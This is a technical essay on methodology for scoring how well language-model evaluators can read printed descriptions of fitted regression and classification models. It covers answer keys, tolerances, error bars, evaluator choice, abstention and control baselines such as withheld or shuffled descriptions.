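Language models may also react to details that don't matter to the task. *Robustness is Important* (2025), which tests how well language models fit simple linear data, measures this separately from accuracy and calls it "task-irrelevant prediction sensitivity". An examiner can check for it by renaming the features, or by wording the same question in two ways, while keeping the fitted model the same. Any change in the result then can't come from the fitted model.

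### Correct according to the model or the data

The examiner can get the correct answer to a prediction question by running the fitted model on the input or by using the function that generated the data. The choice hardly matters for the ridge equation, which predicts 5.97 at (2, 0, 0), where the true function gives 6. But the depth-2 tree predicts 0.8 there, so a reader who follows the tree perfectly will give an answer that matches the model but not the true function.

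The opposite can happen too. Suppose that somebody writes a class that predicts with the tree but prints the ridge equation. The reader answers 5.97, which is nearly right about the data and badly wrong about the model. With a tolerance of 0.1, the three cases come out as follows:

| Printed description | Model predicts | Reader answers | Marked against the fitted model | Marked against the true rule |
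|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge equation, from ridge regression | 5.97 | 5.97 | Pass | Pass |
| Tree, from the tree | 0.8 | 0.8 | Pass | Fail |
| Ridge equation, from the tree | 0.8 | 5.97 | Fail | Pass |

If a is the reader's answer, m the model's prediction and t the true value, then

$$|a - t| \le |a - m| + |m - t|.$$

The term |a − m| is the reading error, and |m − t| is the model's own error. Marking answers against the fitted model measures only the reading error, while marking them against the true rule mixes in the model's error. For the tree, the reading error is zero and the model's error is 5.2.

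There is a reasonable case for using the true rule, because an agent usually reads a model to learn about the data, and a tree that is easy to follow but wrong by 5.2 will mislead it. Some questions also make little sense without the true rule. For example, if a question asks which feature in the ridge equation has no effect, the expected answer "x₂" has to come from the true rule or from a cut-off below which an effect counts as negligible, because every feature in the equation has some effect, even x₂, whose coefficient is 0.03.

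The procedure already measures accuracy separately, on real datasets. If the interpretability score also includes the model's errors, an inaccurate model will look harder to read than it is, and the same errors will lower both of the scores that the chart compares. The choice of artificial data would also favour some model families over others. For example, a linear model would lose almost no points on data from a linear rule, while a small tree would fail many questions however clearly it was printed.

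The last row of the table is a stronger objection, because there scoring answers against the true rule gives credit to a description that does not match the model. This can happen in practice, because HingeEBM prints a linear equation but can add a hidden correction when it predicts. The fitted model is therefore the better default answer key for any question about what a model does. Questions about the data can also be useful, but they need a separate score.

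Singh and colleagues use both kinds of correct answer, but their paper does not list which kind each test uses. The published scores therefore combine reading and accuracy in unknown proportions. Anyone who wants to reuse the suite to compare model families should first check the test code to find out which kind each test uses.

The paper also does not specify how the compactness questions are marked. These ask whether a reader could compute the model in at most ten operations, or some other number. If a program counts the operations in each fitted model to set the expected answer, a reader who correctly answers "no" about a large model will pass. If the expected answer is always "yes", a large model will fail however well the reader understands it, and the test becomes another measure of size. The pass rates, 81% in development and 67% held out, are compatible with either method.

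The question also has to define what counts as an operation. A tree of depth 3 takes 11 operations by the count that Slack and colleagues used, which exceeds the limit of ten, but it takes only three if only comparisons count.

Some researchers avoid the gap between model and data by leaving out the fitting step. *Learning outside the Black-Box* (2020) uses a linear function of three features as if it were the black box. The correct importance of each feature is then its coefficient (after rescaling), and the experiment measures how far each explanation method's answer is from the coefficients at 30 test points. *FIND* likewise compares descriptions with hand-written functions. Known functions can't be used to score a model class, since nothing learns from data, but they are a good way to try out new questions. The examiner prints the function as the description and asks the questions about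 it. If a capable evaluator fails one of them, the cause can't be an inaccurate model.

### Setting the tolerance

Singh and colleagues allow for small numerical differences without giving the amounts, so an examiner has to choose them. The lower limit comes from rounding. A coefficient printed to two decimal places can be off by up to 0.005, while the model itself predicts with the full number. A reader who makes no mistakes can therefore still miss the model's prediction by as much as

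$$0.005\Big(1 + \sum_j |x_j|\Big).$$

This is 0.015 at (2, 0, 0) but 0.185 with twelve features all set to 3, so a tolerance of 0.1 could fail a reader who made no mistakes.

The upper limit on the tolerance depends on the mistakes the question should catch. A wrong sign on the second coefficient of the ridge equation shifts the answer at (2, 1, 0) by almost 4, which is outside any sensible tolerance. But if the reader forgets the intercept at (2, 0, 0), the answer is 5.96 instead of 5.97. No practical tolerance will separate the two, so this question can't show whether the reader used the intercept. It helps to work out the likely wrong answers in advance and change the inputs if any are too close to the right one.

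A tolerance set as a percentage of the correct answer is too strict when that answer is near zero. At (0, 0, 0) the ridge model predicts 0.01, so a 5% tolerance would be 0.0005. A fixed percentage of the standard deviation of the model's predictions is safer. If the features follow standard normal distributions, that standard deviation is about 3.6 for the ridge model, so a 5% tolerance would be 0.18 for every input.

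The tolerance for a counterfactual answer should apply to the model's prediction, not to the input. Suppose that x₀ and x₁ are 0 and the target is 0.31. The reader uses the printed equation to find x₂ = 0.30 ÷ 0.03 = 10. If the coefficient was 0.034 before rounding, the exact answer is about 8.8. The reader's input is then off by about 1.2, but the model predicts 0.35 at x₂ = 10, which is only 0.04 from the target.

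### Spreading the difficulty

Questions that nearly all models pass, or nearly all fail, do little to distinguish models. If a share p of models passes a question, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% but only about 0.03 at 97%. By this standard, the development set's pass rates are reasonably well spread. Three of its 43 tests have pass rates above 95%, five are below 30%, and the rest are between 35% and 90%.

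An ambiguous question can have the same middling pass rate as a good one, so the examiner should also check that models which do well on the other questions tend to pass this one. Pass rates also depend on the evaluator, and questions that suit one language model may be too easy for a newer one. For that reason, a few very hard questions are worth keeping, as long as they passed the trial on a known function.

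### Questions for classifiers

The suite covers only models that predict a number, and Singh and colleagues name classification as a natural next step. Most of the test categories carry over to classifiers. For example, the ridge equation becomes a classifier if results above 5 count as "high" and all others as "low". The point question then asks for the label at (2, 0, 0), which is "high". The counterfactual question asks for the value of x₀ at which the label changes when x₁ and x₂ are 0, which is (5 − 0.01) ÷ 2.98, or about 1.67. With three or more classes, the counterfactual question must also name the target label.

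Guessing is a bigger problem when the model is a classifier. A random guess between two labels is right half the time, and if 90% of the test inputs are "low", a reader who always answers "low" scores 90%. The examiner can choose equal numbers of inputs from each class, much as Slack and colleagues did for their human participants. The examiner can also pair inputs from either side of the boundary and require the reader to get both right, so independent random guesses pass only a quarter of the time. For example, the equation gives 4.78 at x₀ = 1.6 and 5.37 at x₀ = 1.8, so the labels differ. If the classifier also reports a probability, the question can ask for that instead, with a tolerance as before.

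Questions about which features matter can be marked in more detail. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, in *Pando*, have agents predict the decisions of models that follow known decision-tree rules. They score the agents on their accuracy for new cases and, separately, on the fields that the rule uses. For the fields they use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of named fields that are correct) and recall (the share of correct fields that the agent named):

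$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If a rule uses x₀ and x₁ and the reader names x₀, x₁ and x₂, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Pass-or-fail marking would give this reader zero, the same as a reader who named only x₂. Partial credit would also suit regression questions that ask for every negligible feature, where a reader who misses one feature currently scores zero.

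## Running the tests and reading the score

A test score depends on the reader as well as on the printed description. If an evaluator E receives a description D and n questions, the score is an estimate of

$$S(D,E)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(E\text{ answers question }i\text{ correctly}\mid D).$$

The formula contains a probability because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. E covers the version of the language model, the prompt, the space it has for reasoning and any tools it can use. Changing any of these can change the score even if the fitted model stays the same.

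### What the evaluator is allowed to do

Access to code probably makes the biggest difference. An evaluator that could call a model's `predict` method could answer point questions by running it and counterfactual questions by trying inputs until one worked. TabPFN would then score as well as the ridge equation, and the test would no longer measure anything about the description.

A less drastic option is to let the evaluator run code but give it only the printed text. It can then copy the equation into Python to do the arithmetic. When models added two long numbers in *AI-rithmetic* (2026), accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could execute code. Printed coefficients are much shorter than those numbers, but a prediction with twelve features takes 24 operations in a row. Tools help most with long computations. On the longest problems in *Tool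 Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), frontier models got 1% right without tools and 88% with them.

If the evaluator can run code, the score mainly measures whether the description contains the necessary information, so a random forest printed in full could score nearly as well as a short equation. If the evaluator has to work from the text alone, as in Singh and colleagues' tests, the score also measures how hard the information is to use, which is closer to simulatability. The agents in their data-analysis experiments could run code, though, so the score may understate how well those agents could use a long description.

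The evaluator's token limit must also leave room for reasoning. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied language models that grade other models' answers and found that some reasoning models returned empty replies when the limit left room only for a score. An automatic grader would mark these replies wrong, so the examiner should count them separately and repeat those calls with a higher limit.

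Asking several questions in one call would save money. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 classify the rows of a table, and its accuracy hardly changed when they asked for half or a quarter as many labels at a time. Questions about a fitted model are riskier to combine, because one can reveal the answer to another. A counterfactual question, for example, includes an output that the model can produce.

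### Swapping the evaluator

Singh and colleagues used GPT-4o as the evaluator in most of their experiments. To test how much this mattered, they had two other language models answer the questions for 41 models from one of their runs, including standard ones. GPT-5.4's scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83, and Claude Haiku 4.5's at 0.85. GPT-5.4 was generally stricter than GPT-4o, and Haiku more lenient. The researchers also reworded the prompt for Haiku and told it to use only the printed model, so the leniency could come from the prompt or from Haiku itself.

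These correlations show that the evaluators broadly agree about which descriptions are easy and which are very hard. They are weaker evidence about the order of the best models, because a few very low scores can produce a high correlation. Individual scores differed a lot between evaluators. The score for gradient-boosted trees fell from 0.53 with GPT-4o to 0.15 with GPT-5.4, while scores for the smallest decision trees rose. Repeating the evaluation with three random seeds gave a standard deviation below 0.03 for both evaluators, so chance variation between runs can't explain the drop for gradient-boosted trees.

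Singh and colleagues say in the text that they used the 43 development tests here, but in the figure caption they say they used the held-out tests. The agreement would be more convincing on the held-out tests, because the coding agent had designed its models to do well on the development tests with GPT-4o as the reader.

### When the evaluator declines to answer

The scores of the EBM and TabPFN fell to about zero under GPT-5.4. Singh and colleagues attribute many of the drops to abstention: GPT-5.4 declined to answer when the description lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes answered anyway and was occasionally right by chance. This is plausible for TabPFN, which had scored only 0.17 on the held-out tests with GPT-4o. (Withholding the description altogether would show how much of that was guessing.)

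That explanation is less satisfying for the EBM, which had scored 0.49 on the held-out tests. Most of the questions ask for a number, so guessing would not get half of them right. A score near zero also means failing the easiest questions, such as which feature matters most. GPT-5.4 may have abstained too readily when a description was long. It may also have run out of tokens and returned nothing, as some of Anand's judges did, since scores fell most for the long descriptions. The researchers don't report how many answers were abstentions, so it is hard to tell.

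A pass-or-fail score counts an abstention as a wrong answer. Suppose an evaluator gets 60 of 157 questions right for each of two models, but abstains on the other 97 for the first model and answers them wrongly for the second. Both models score 0.38, but the second model's description is more dangerous because it misleads its reader. Leaving abstentions out of the total would let an evaluator score 90% by answering only ten easy questions and getting nine right. It is better to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The prompt should also state, in the same words for every evaluator, whether abstaining is allowed.

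### Designing models for a different reader

Singh and colleagues also repeated the whole design process with GPT-5.4 as the evaluator. The coding agent produced 87 models, and the best scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on the held-out tests, compared with 0.69 for ordinary linear regression. That lead is at most about six questions out of 157, and picking the best of 87 models favours models that scored well by chance.

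The agent favoured additive models built from bent lines or small trees when GPT-4o was the reader, but with GPT-5.4 it moved towards penalised linear models, procedures that choose a different model for each dataset, and compact trees trained to imitate larger models. The shift would make sense if GPT-5.4 gave less credit for complicated descriptions. But some of it may be chance, because this was a single run, and the researchers found that runs varied a great deal even with the same coding agent, the same reasoning effort and only minor changes to the prompt. The accuracy ranks from this run are also on a different scale from those in the main results, where linear regression has a rank of at least 0.60 rather than 0.09.

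### Newer models as readers

These evaluators are no longer current. By October 2026, the rule-reasoning benchmark *RuleTrek* (2026) covered GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna. Several recent studies test skills that an evaluator needs, but none uses the printed description of a fitted regression model.

Following a path through a tree resembles following a chain of rules. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5 stayed accurate on yes-or-no questions that needed up to about 16 steps of deduction. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well up to 12 steps but was close to guessing at 22. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), which used a different set of logic problems, GPT-4o was already close to guessing at a depth of 8. GPT-5.5 should easily be able to follow a balanced tree with 500 leaves, because a prediction takes about nine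 comparisons and each one determines which branch to take next.

Branching also seems to be less of an obstacle than it was. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that language models generally got worse at predicting a program's output as the number of decisions in it grew, but Gemini 3 Pro did not. Exceptions are still difficult. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), frontier models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 applied shallow legal rules perfectly but failed on long chains of exceptions to exceptions. Rule-based models whose later rules override earlier ones may cause the same problem.

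For equations and tables, how many columns the reader must combine seems to matter more than how many it must search. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude Opus 4.6, without tools, could locate one column among 60 and copy from it almost perfectly. When the useful information was spread over more columns, Claude's accuracy fell, while ordinary classifiers stayed as accurate or improved. Claude had to infer the pattern from labelled rows, which is harder than applying printed coefficients, but the result is consistent with the 24% pass rate on development questions with twelve active features.

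Layout can affect the answers too. In *TABVERSE* (2026), models' accuracy varied more between HTML, LaTeX and Markdown versions of a table when they read the table as text than when they saw it as an image. Some kinds of printout may also be more useful to a language model than others. *VERBA* (2025) had language models describe how classifiers differ, and printing the classifiers' internal structure helped more for decision trees than for logistic regression and neural networks.

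A newer evaluator will probably find long trees and equations easier, which would narrow the gap between large and small models. But scores can also fall, as they did with GPT-5.4. Anyone who changes evaluators should run the old and new ones on the same descriptions before comparing scores from different years.

### How precise one score is

Even with a fixed evaluator, a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the examiner could have asked. If a model passes a share s of n independent questions, the standard error is

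$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

A score of 0.71 has a standard error of 0.036 on the 157 held-out tests and 0.069 on the 43 development tests. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.64 to 0.78 on the held-out tests and from 0.57 to 0.85 on the development tests.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that intervals of this kind are too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate. For a score of 0.71 on 43 questions, the Wilson interval is similar to the usual one, at 0.56 to 0.82. The two differ most for scores near 0 and 1. If the EBM failed all 43 questions, the usual formula would give a standard error of zero, while the Wilson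 interval would run from 0 to 0.08.

Repeating each question reduces only the part of the error that comes from the evaluator's own inconsistency. Miller writes the variance of the score as

$$\operatorname{Var}(s)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n},$$

where x is the chance of a correct answer on a randomly chosen question, σᵢ² is the variance of repeated answers to question i, and K is the number of repeats. How much repetition helps depends on the size of the second term. For a 164-question programming benchmark, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a comparison between two language models at 4%, or 1–2% after averaging over repeated answers.

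The seed experiment by Singh and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much repeated runs help. If the standard deviation between runs was 0.03 on 43 tests, unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error of a 0.71 score only from 0.069 to 0.062. If that standard deviation was instead measured on 157 tests, unlimited repeats would reduce the error from 0.036 to 0.020. The contradiction about which tests the experiment used therefore also affects whether repeats are worthwhile. With 43 tests, writing more tests would clearly help more than repeating runs.

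Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's answers are, as an alternative to repeats. An evaluator that is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question may become right every time, and one that is right 40% of the time may become wrong every time. The answers are then more consistent, but the differences between questions are larger and the average score may change. A low temperature also does not guarantee identical answers, since *MARO* (2026) cites evidence that outputs vary even under settings meant to be deterministic.

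Perfect consistency can also be a sign that the service is storing replies and sending them again. In Anand's experiment, this happened at first with 99.8% of the repeated calls. Anand discovered it from the identification numbers attached to the replies. An examiner who didn't keep those numbers might wrongly conclude that the evaluator always gives the same answer.

None of this removes the effect of choosing one evaluator over another. Anand separates the sources of error in a similar way. With m for fitted models, q for questions, e for evaluators and r for repeats, the error variance is

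$$\frac{\sigma_{mq}^2}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma_{me}^2}{n_e}+\frac{\sigma_{mqe}^2}{n_q n_e}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_q n_e n_r}.$$

The second term represents the tendency of some evaluators to favour particular models, as GPT-4o favoured gradient-boosted trees more than GPT-5.4 did. It doesn't depend on the number of questions, so only adding evaluators can reduce it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) extends the argument to the choice of prompt and temperature. Adding questions narrows the interval but doesn't change the error from these choices.

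Anand measured this effect for judges that gave marks from 0 to 5, and it nearly disappeared when the judges chose the better of two answers. It may therefore be smaller or larger for questions with an answer key. The effect is an error only if the score is supposed to apply to language models in general. Somebody who only wants to know how well GPT-5.4 reads a description can run the test with GPT-5.4 alone.

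### Comparing two models

Suppose that model A passes 111 of the 157 held-out tests and model B passes 101. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a standard error of about 0.053 for the difference, which is nearly as large as the difference itself. But both models faced the same questions, so the examiner can compare them one question at a time:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 91 | 20 |
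| A fails | 10 | 36 |

The 127 questions on which the models agree don't favour either one. On the other 30, A wins 20 to 10, so the gap is 10/157, or 0.064. The standard error of the paired difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{30-10^2/157}}{157}\approx 0.035.$$

Pairing has reduced the uncertainty by about a third without any additional calls. For an exact test, imagine that the two descriptions are equally readable, so each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, is then

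$$p=2\sum_{k=20}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\frac{1}{2^{30}}\approx 0.10.$$

This is weak evidence that A is easier to read. A split of 21 to 9 would give p ≈ 0.04, so a single question determines whether the result meets the usual 5% threshold. The calculation requires each model's result on every question, so it can't be done from the published totals alone.

### Questions that come in groups

Both the standard error and the exact test assume that the questions are independent, but the 157 held-out tests fall into about 54 groups of two or three variants. In three of the tests, for example, the task is to find the feature value that produces a target prediction on linear data. A description that makes one of them easy will probably make the other two easy, so the third adds less information than a new kind of question would.

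If ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly

$$\sqrt{1+1.94\rho}$$

for groups of these sizes. At ρ = 0.5, the standard error of a 0.71 score rises from 0.036 to 0.051. At ρ = 1, when the variants always pass or fail together, it is 0.062, almost as high as for the 43 development tests. The real correlation is unknown, but the effect can be substantial. Miller found that allowing for groups nearly doubled the standard error on a benchmark that contains the same mathematics questions in several languages.

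The comparison between A and B has the same problem. If their 30 disagreements were 15 pairs of variants that always gave the same result, A would have won 10 to 5, and p would be about 0.30.

One remedy is to draw whole groups at random, with replacement, and recalculate the score many times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases of the same question. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and grouped results. With very few groups, even these corrections can give intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the groups worked at every size they tried.

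### What it costs

Singh and colleagues estimate that a call to GPT-4o used 1,050 tokens on average, including the prompt and a short answer. Testing one model therefore takes about 165,000 tokens on all 157 held-out questions and about 45,000 on the 43 development questions. They assume GPT-5.4 uses twice as many tokens per call because it reasons at greater length, which brings the held-out total to about 330,000.

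The estimate of $0.0325 per call in the section on choosing a measure was for 7,000 tokens. If cost is proportional to token count, the held-out tests would cost about 77 cents per model with GPT-4o, or roughly $230 for 300 models. Asking every question five times would raise the total to about $1,150.

Long descriptions can cost far more than average, because every call includes the whole text. The additive model of pneumonia deaths that Bordt and colleagues printed in 43,592 tokens would need about 6.8 million tokens for 157 questions. Providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for text they have recently processed, so putting the description before the question and keeping it identical across calls saves money.

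## Checking that the answers come from the model description

An evaluator can answer a question about a fitted model correctly without learning anything from the printed description, because it may know the subject, guess well or find a clue in the question. For example, if the answer to "Which feature matters most, x₀, x₁ or x₂?" is x₀, an evaluator that always names the first feature will get the same score as one that compares the coefficients in the ridge equation. The examiner can find out how often correct answers don't depend on the description by changing or removing it and asking the same questions again.

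### Withholding the description

The most basic control is the no-description baseline, which is the share of correct answers when the description is left out. The rest of the prompt should stay the same, including the number and names of the features, and should include an instruction to give a best guess. Otherwise, an evaluator that abstains without a description, as GPT-5.4 might, would get a baseline of zero even if it guesses when a description is long and confusing.

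This control matters most when the prompt contains other useful information. In *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024) gave judges a table, a question and an explanation of how a system had answered, and asked them to predict the system's answer. A capable judge could work out the correct answer from the table alone, and this would match the system's answer whenever the system was correct. Measuring how much the explanation helped therefore requires a comparison in which judges don't see it.

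Without a description, the evaluator receives the same prompt whichever model the question is about, so the examiner can collect one set of baseline answers and mark it against every model's answer key. For the held-out tests, this takes about 157 calls in total, however many models are tested. Some counterfactual questions are an exception because Singh and colleagues run the fitted model to set the target value, which makes the question vary by model.

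### The corrected gain

Suppose that the description enables the evaluator to answer a share u of the questions, and that it guesses the rest correctly at the baseline rate b. Its score is then s = u + (1 − u)b. Solving for u gives the corrected gain:

$$u = \frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

For example, a score of 0.71 with a baseline of 0.10 gives 0.61 ÷ 0.90, or 0.68.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the same formula under the name "normalized simulatability gain". They tested whether language models' explanations of their own decisions help others predict what the models will do. Eighteen models classified cases, such as patients who might have heart disease, and explained their answers. Five language models, four of them from the eighteen, then predicted how each model would classify a similar case that differed in one or two features. With GPT-5.2's explanations,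 their accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a corrected gain of 0.35.

The division corrects for high baselines, which leave little room for improvement. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also notes that raw differences can be near zero simply because people or language models were already predicting well. In the experiments of Mayne and colleagues, explanations added 11.9 percentage points for the predictor with the lowest baseline (65.0%) and only 4.8 points for the one with the highest (79.4%). The corrected gains are 0.34 and 0.23, so the correction removes only part of the difference.

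The formula assumes that lucky guesses are spread evenly over the questions. This may be wrong, since the questions that are easiest to guess are often also the easiest to answer from a description. If the evaluator could have used the description to answer every question it can guess, the true share in the example is the full 0.71. If it could have used the description to answer none of them, the share is 0.61. The estimate of 0.68 lies between these limits, which move further apart as the baseline rises. Dividing by 1 − b also increases random error. On the 157 held-out tests, the standard error of 0.036 for a score of 0.71 becomes 0.040 with a baseline of 0.10 and 0.072 with a baseline of 0.50, even if the baseline is known exactly.

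When all models share one baseline, the correction leaves their order unchanged but changes the ratios between their scores, so it is safer to compare differences. Singh and colleagues point out that HingeEBM, one of the coding agent's designs, has over four times the interpretability score of TabPFN (0.71 against 0.17). With a baseline of 0.10, the corrected scores would be 0.68 and 0.08, a ratio of more than eight. With a baseline of 0.17, TabPFN's corrected score would be zero and the ratio would be undefined.

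### Substituting another model's description

An evaluator with no description can only guess, but one with the wrong description has something to follow. Suppose that the examiner asks about the ridge model but supplies an equation fitted to unrelated data:

```
y = 0.42*x0 - 1.15*x1 + 3.60*x2 + 0.88
```

A reader who uses this text will predict 1.72 at (2, 0, 0), where the ridge model predicts 5.97, and will name x₂ as the most important feature. The score should fall sharply, possibly below the no-description baseline, because a reader who follows the equation no longer makes lucky guesses. If the score stays high, the answers are coming from something other than the text.

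Substituting a description of another model fitted to the same data tests whether the original description contains information about its particular model, not just about the data. If a random forest has learned the rule y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ well, the ridge equation will give roughly the right answer to many questions about the forest. The forest's own description therefore has to lead to more accurate answers than the ridge equation does.

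Mayne and colleagues ran a test of this second kind. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model family that had given the same answer to the original case, and calculated the corrected gain again:

| Model family | With its own explanation | With another family's explanation | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
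| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The researchers emphasise the small but consistent advantage of a model's own explanation, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. For test design, the more important result is that about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model. One reason may be that capable models weigh the same facts about a patient in similar ways. Another may be that the predictors expected the model's answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17–39% of cases without an explanation, but in only 12–20% with one. Almost any sensible explanation could correct that tendency, including one from another model.

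### Shuffling the feature names

To check for habits about names, the examiner can exchange the names in the description, the questions and the answer key while leaving the model alone. The ridge equation might become:

```
y = 1.97*x0 + 0.03*x1 + 2.98*x2 + 0.01
```

The equation is just as hard to use as before, but x₂ is now the most important feature, so the answer x₀ is wrong. A reader who always gives that answer would be right a third of the time over all six arrangements of the three names. The order of the terms should change too, as it does here, so that the largest coefficient doesn't always come first.

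Shuffling the variable names reveals more when the names are meaningful. A reader who hears that a model predicts apartment prices will guess that floor area raises the price. If the examiner swaps "floor area" and "distance to the station" throughout, that guess becomes wrong, but a reader who follows the equation can still answer correctly. When Rezaei and Krishnan shuffled the names of chemicals, they hoped that the plausibility ratings would fall, and the ratings did fall. Here the examiner hopes that the score will stay the same, and any drop shows how much the evaluator relied on the names.

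### Adding a description that only leaks answers

The remaining control is a description that explains nothing but gives answers away:

```
Most important feature: x0
Feature with no effect: x2
Prediction at (2, 0, 0): 5.97
```

This text would pass three of the example questions, but nobody could use it to work out the prediction at (1, 1, 0). If it scores higher than real descriptions, the test rewards leaked answers. A list of old answers doesn't help with new questions, but a plain ranking of the features is harder to rule out. It could pass many of the 26 held-out tests on feature attribution, and so score perhaps 0.10 to 0.15, without allowing the reader to calculate a single prediction. Running such a description through the suite would show how much a reader can score from a ranking alone.

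### ConSim

The best evidence on these controls comes from text classifiers. An early benchmark, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su, Russell and Emmons, 2023), used language models to measure how well explanations help to predict another language model's behaviour. It covered many types of explanation but not concept-based ones, as Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) note in *ConSim*.

A concept here is a recurring pattern in a neural network's internal activity. An extraction method finds these patterns, and researchers then describe each one, for example by the five words that activate it most strongly. Poché and colleagues wanted to know which extraction method produces the most useful explanations. They first give a language model, the simulator, a description of the classifier's task, sometimes with the important concepts for each class. They may then show it example texts with the classifier's predictions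 and the concepts behind them. Finally, the simulator predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts without being given explanations for them.

Each full set contained 20 texts to learn from and 20 to predict. The researchers chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a simulator could not do well just by classifying the texts correctly. The classifiers identified people's occupations from short biographies, the sentiment of film reviews and the emotions in tweets. Running 24,560 combinations of settings with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator cost about $7.

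Scores from different datasets are not comparable, so the researchers compared the methods in pairs under identical settings and ranked each by how many rivals it matched or beat. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds up the network's activity by adding parts and never subtracting them, came first. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Using the network's individual neurons as concepts came fourth, and giving no explanation came fifth. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, two other standard methods, ranked below giving no explanation. Without that baseline, the ranking would not have shown that these two methods may have been a hindrance. Non-negative matrix factorisation also ranked first with two Gemini 1.5 models, although the researchers caution that nobody has shown that people would produce the same ranking.

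When the prompt contained the real class names, Poché and colleagues found no clear difference between prompts with and without explanations. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts. So they also ran the experiment with anonymous class names, replacing "surgeon", for example, with "Class_0". Explanations then produced a clear gain.

### What the replication found

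*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with new classifiers, six datasets and four simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. The ranking was broadly the same. The paper also tested two other types of explanation, one that marks the influential words and one that justifies the prediction in prose.

In the simplest baseline, the simulator received only the task and the class names, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, the simulator must also have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. It had no information about this classifier, so most likely the same ambiguous texts led both to the same errors. For example, a biography can leave it unclear whether someone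 is a physician or a surgeon. Balancing right and wrong predictions therefore doesn't ensure a low baseline, so the examiner has to measure it.

Explanations added little. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi, average scores were between about 0.64 and 0.68, and concept explanations generally beat the matching baseline by one to three percentage points. An increase from 0.66 to 0.68 is a corrected gain of only 0.06. Marked words helped significantly only with Qwen, and prose justifications helped none of the three. Llama, the weakest simulator, did worse with every type of explanation.

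Poché and colleagues think the simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves. On IMDB film reviews, simulators that saw only the class names matched the true label more than 90% of the time but agreed with the classifier only about 50% of the time. Across all datasets, different prompts led to the same prediction 77–90% of the time. The content of the explanations also mattered little. For one set of medical occupations, a good method described the concept behind "dentist" with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", while a poor one offered "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it, yet both scored 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier, even where it disagreed, generally lowered the scores.

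The researchers acknowledge that these results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations. Some explanations may have had little to add. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset where the baseline was lower and classes such as anger and annoyance were hard to tell apart. This fits the idea that explanations matter more when the simulator can't easily solve the task alone.

Anonymous classes also had a problem, because an explanation could raise the score just by revealing the class names. The researchers tested this with a fake method whose "concepts" were only the names of the classes, so that its explanation linked Class_0 with "surgeon". The fake method scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation when the names were visible, but 0.138 higher when the classes were anonymous, beating every real method. The best real method, a sparse autoencoder, scored 0.022 lower than the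 fake one, or about 0.116 higher than no explanation. Some of that gain may come from real information about the classifier, but words like "teeth" also reveal which class is "dentist", and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use reasoning, and the tasks were familiar. A stronger model might use the explanations better, but it might also be better at the task itself, which would raise the baseline.

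### Tests with invented features

Little of this seems to apply to the tests of Singh and colleagues. Their features have names like x₀, so a simulator can't rely on background knowledge as it can when it classifies a surgeon's biography. Most of the questions also ask for a number, and only about eight of the 157 held-out tests seem to have two possible answers, such as which of two features matters more. Guessing at random on those eight would add about 0.025 to the score.

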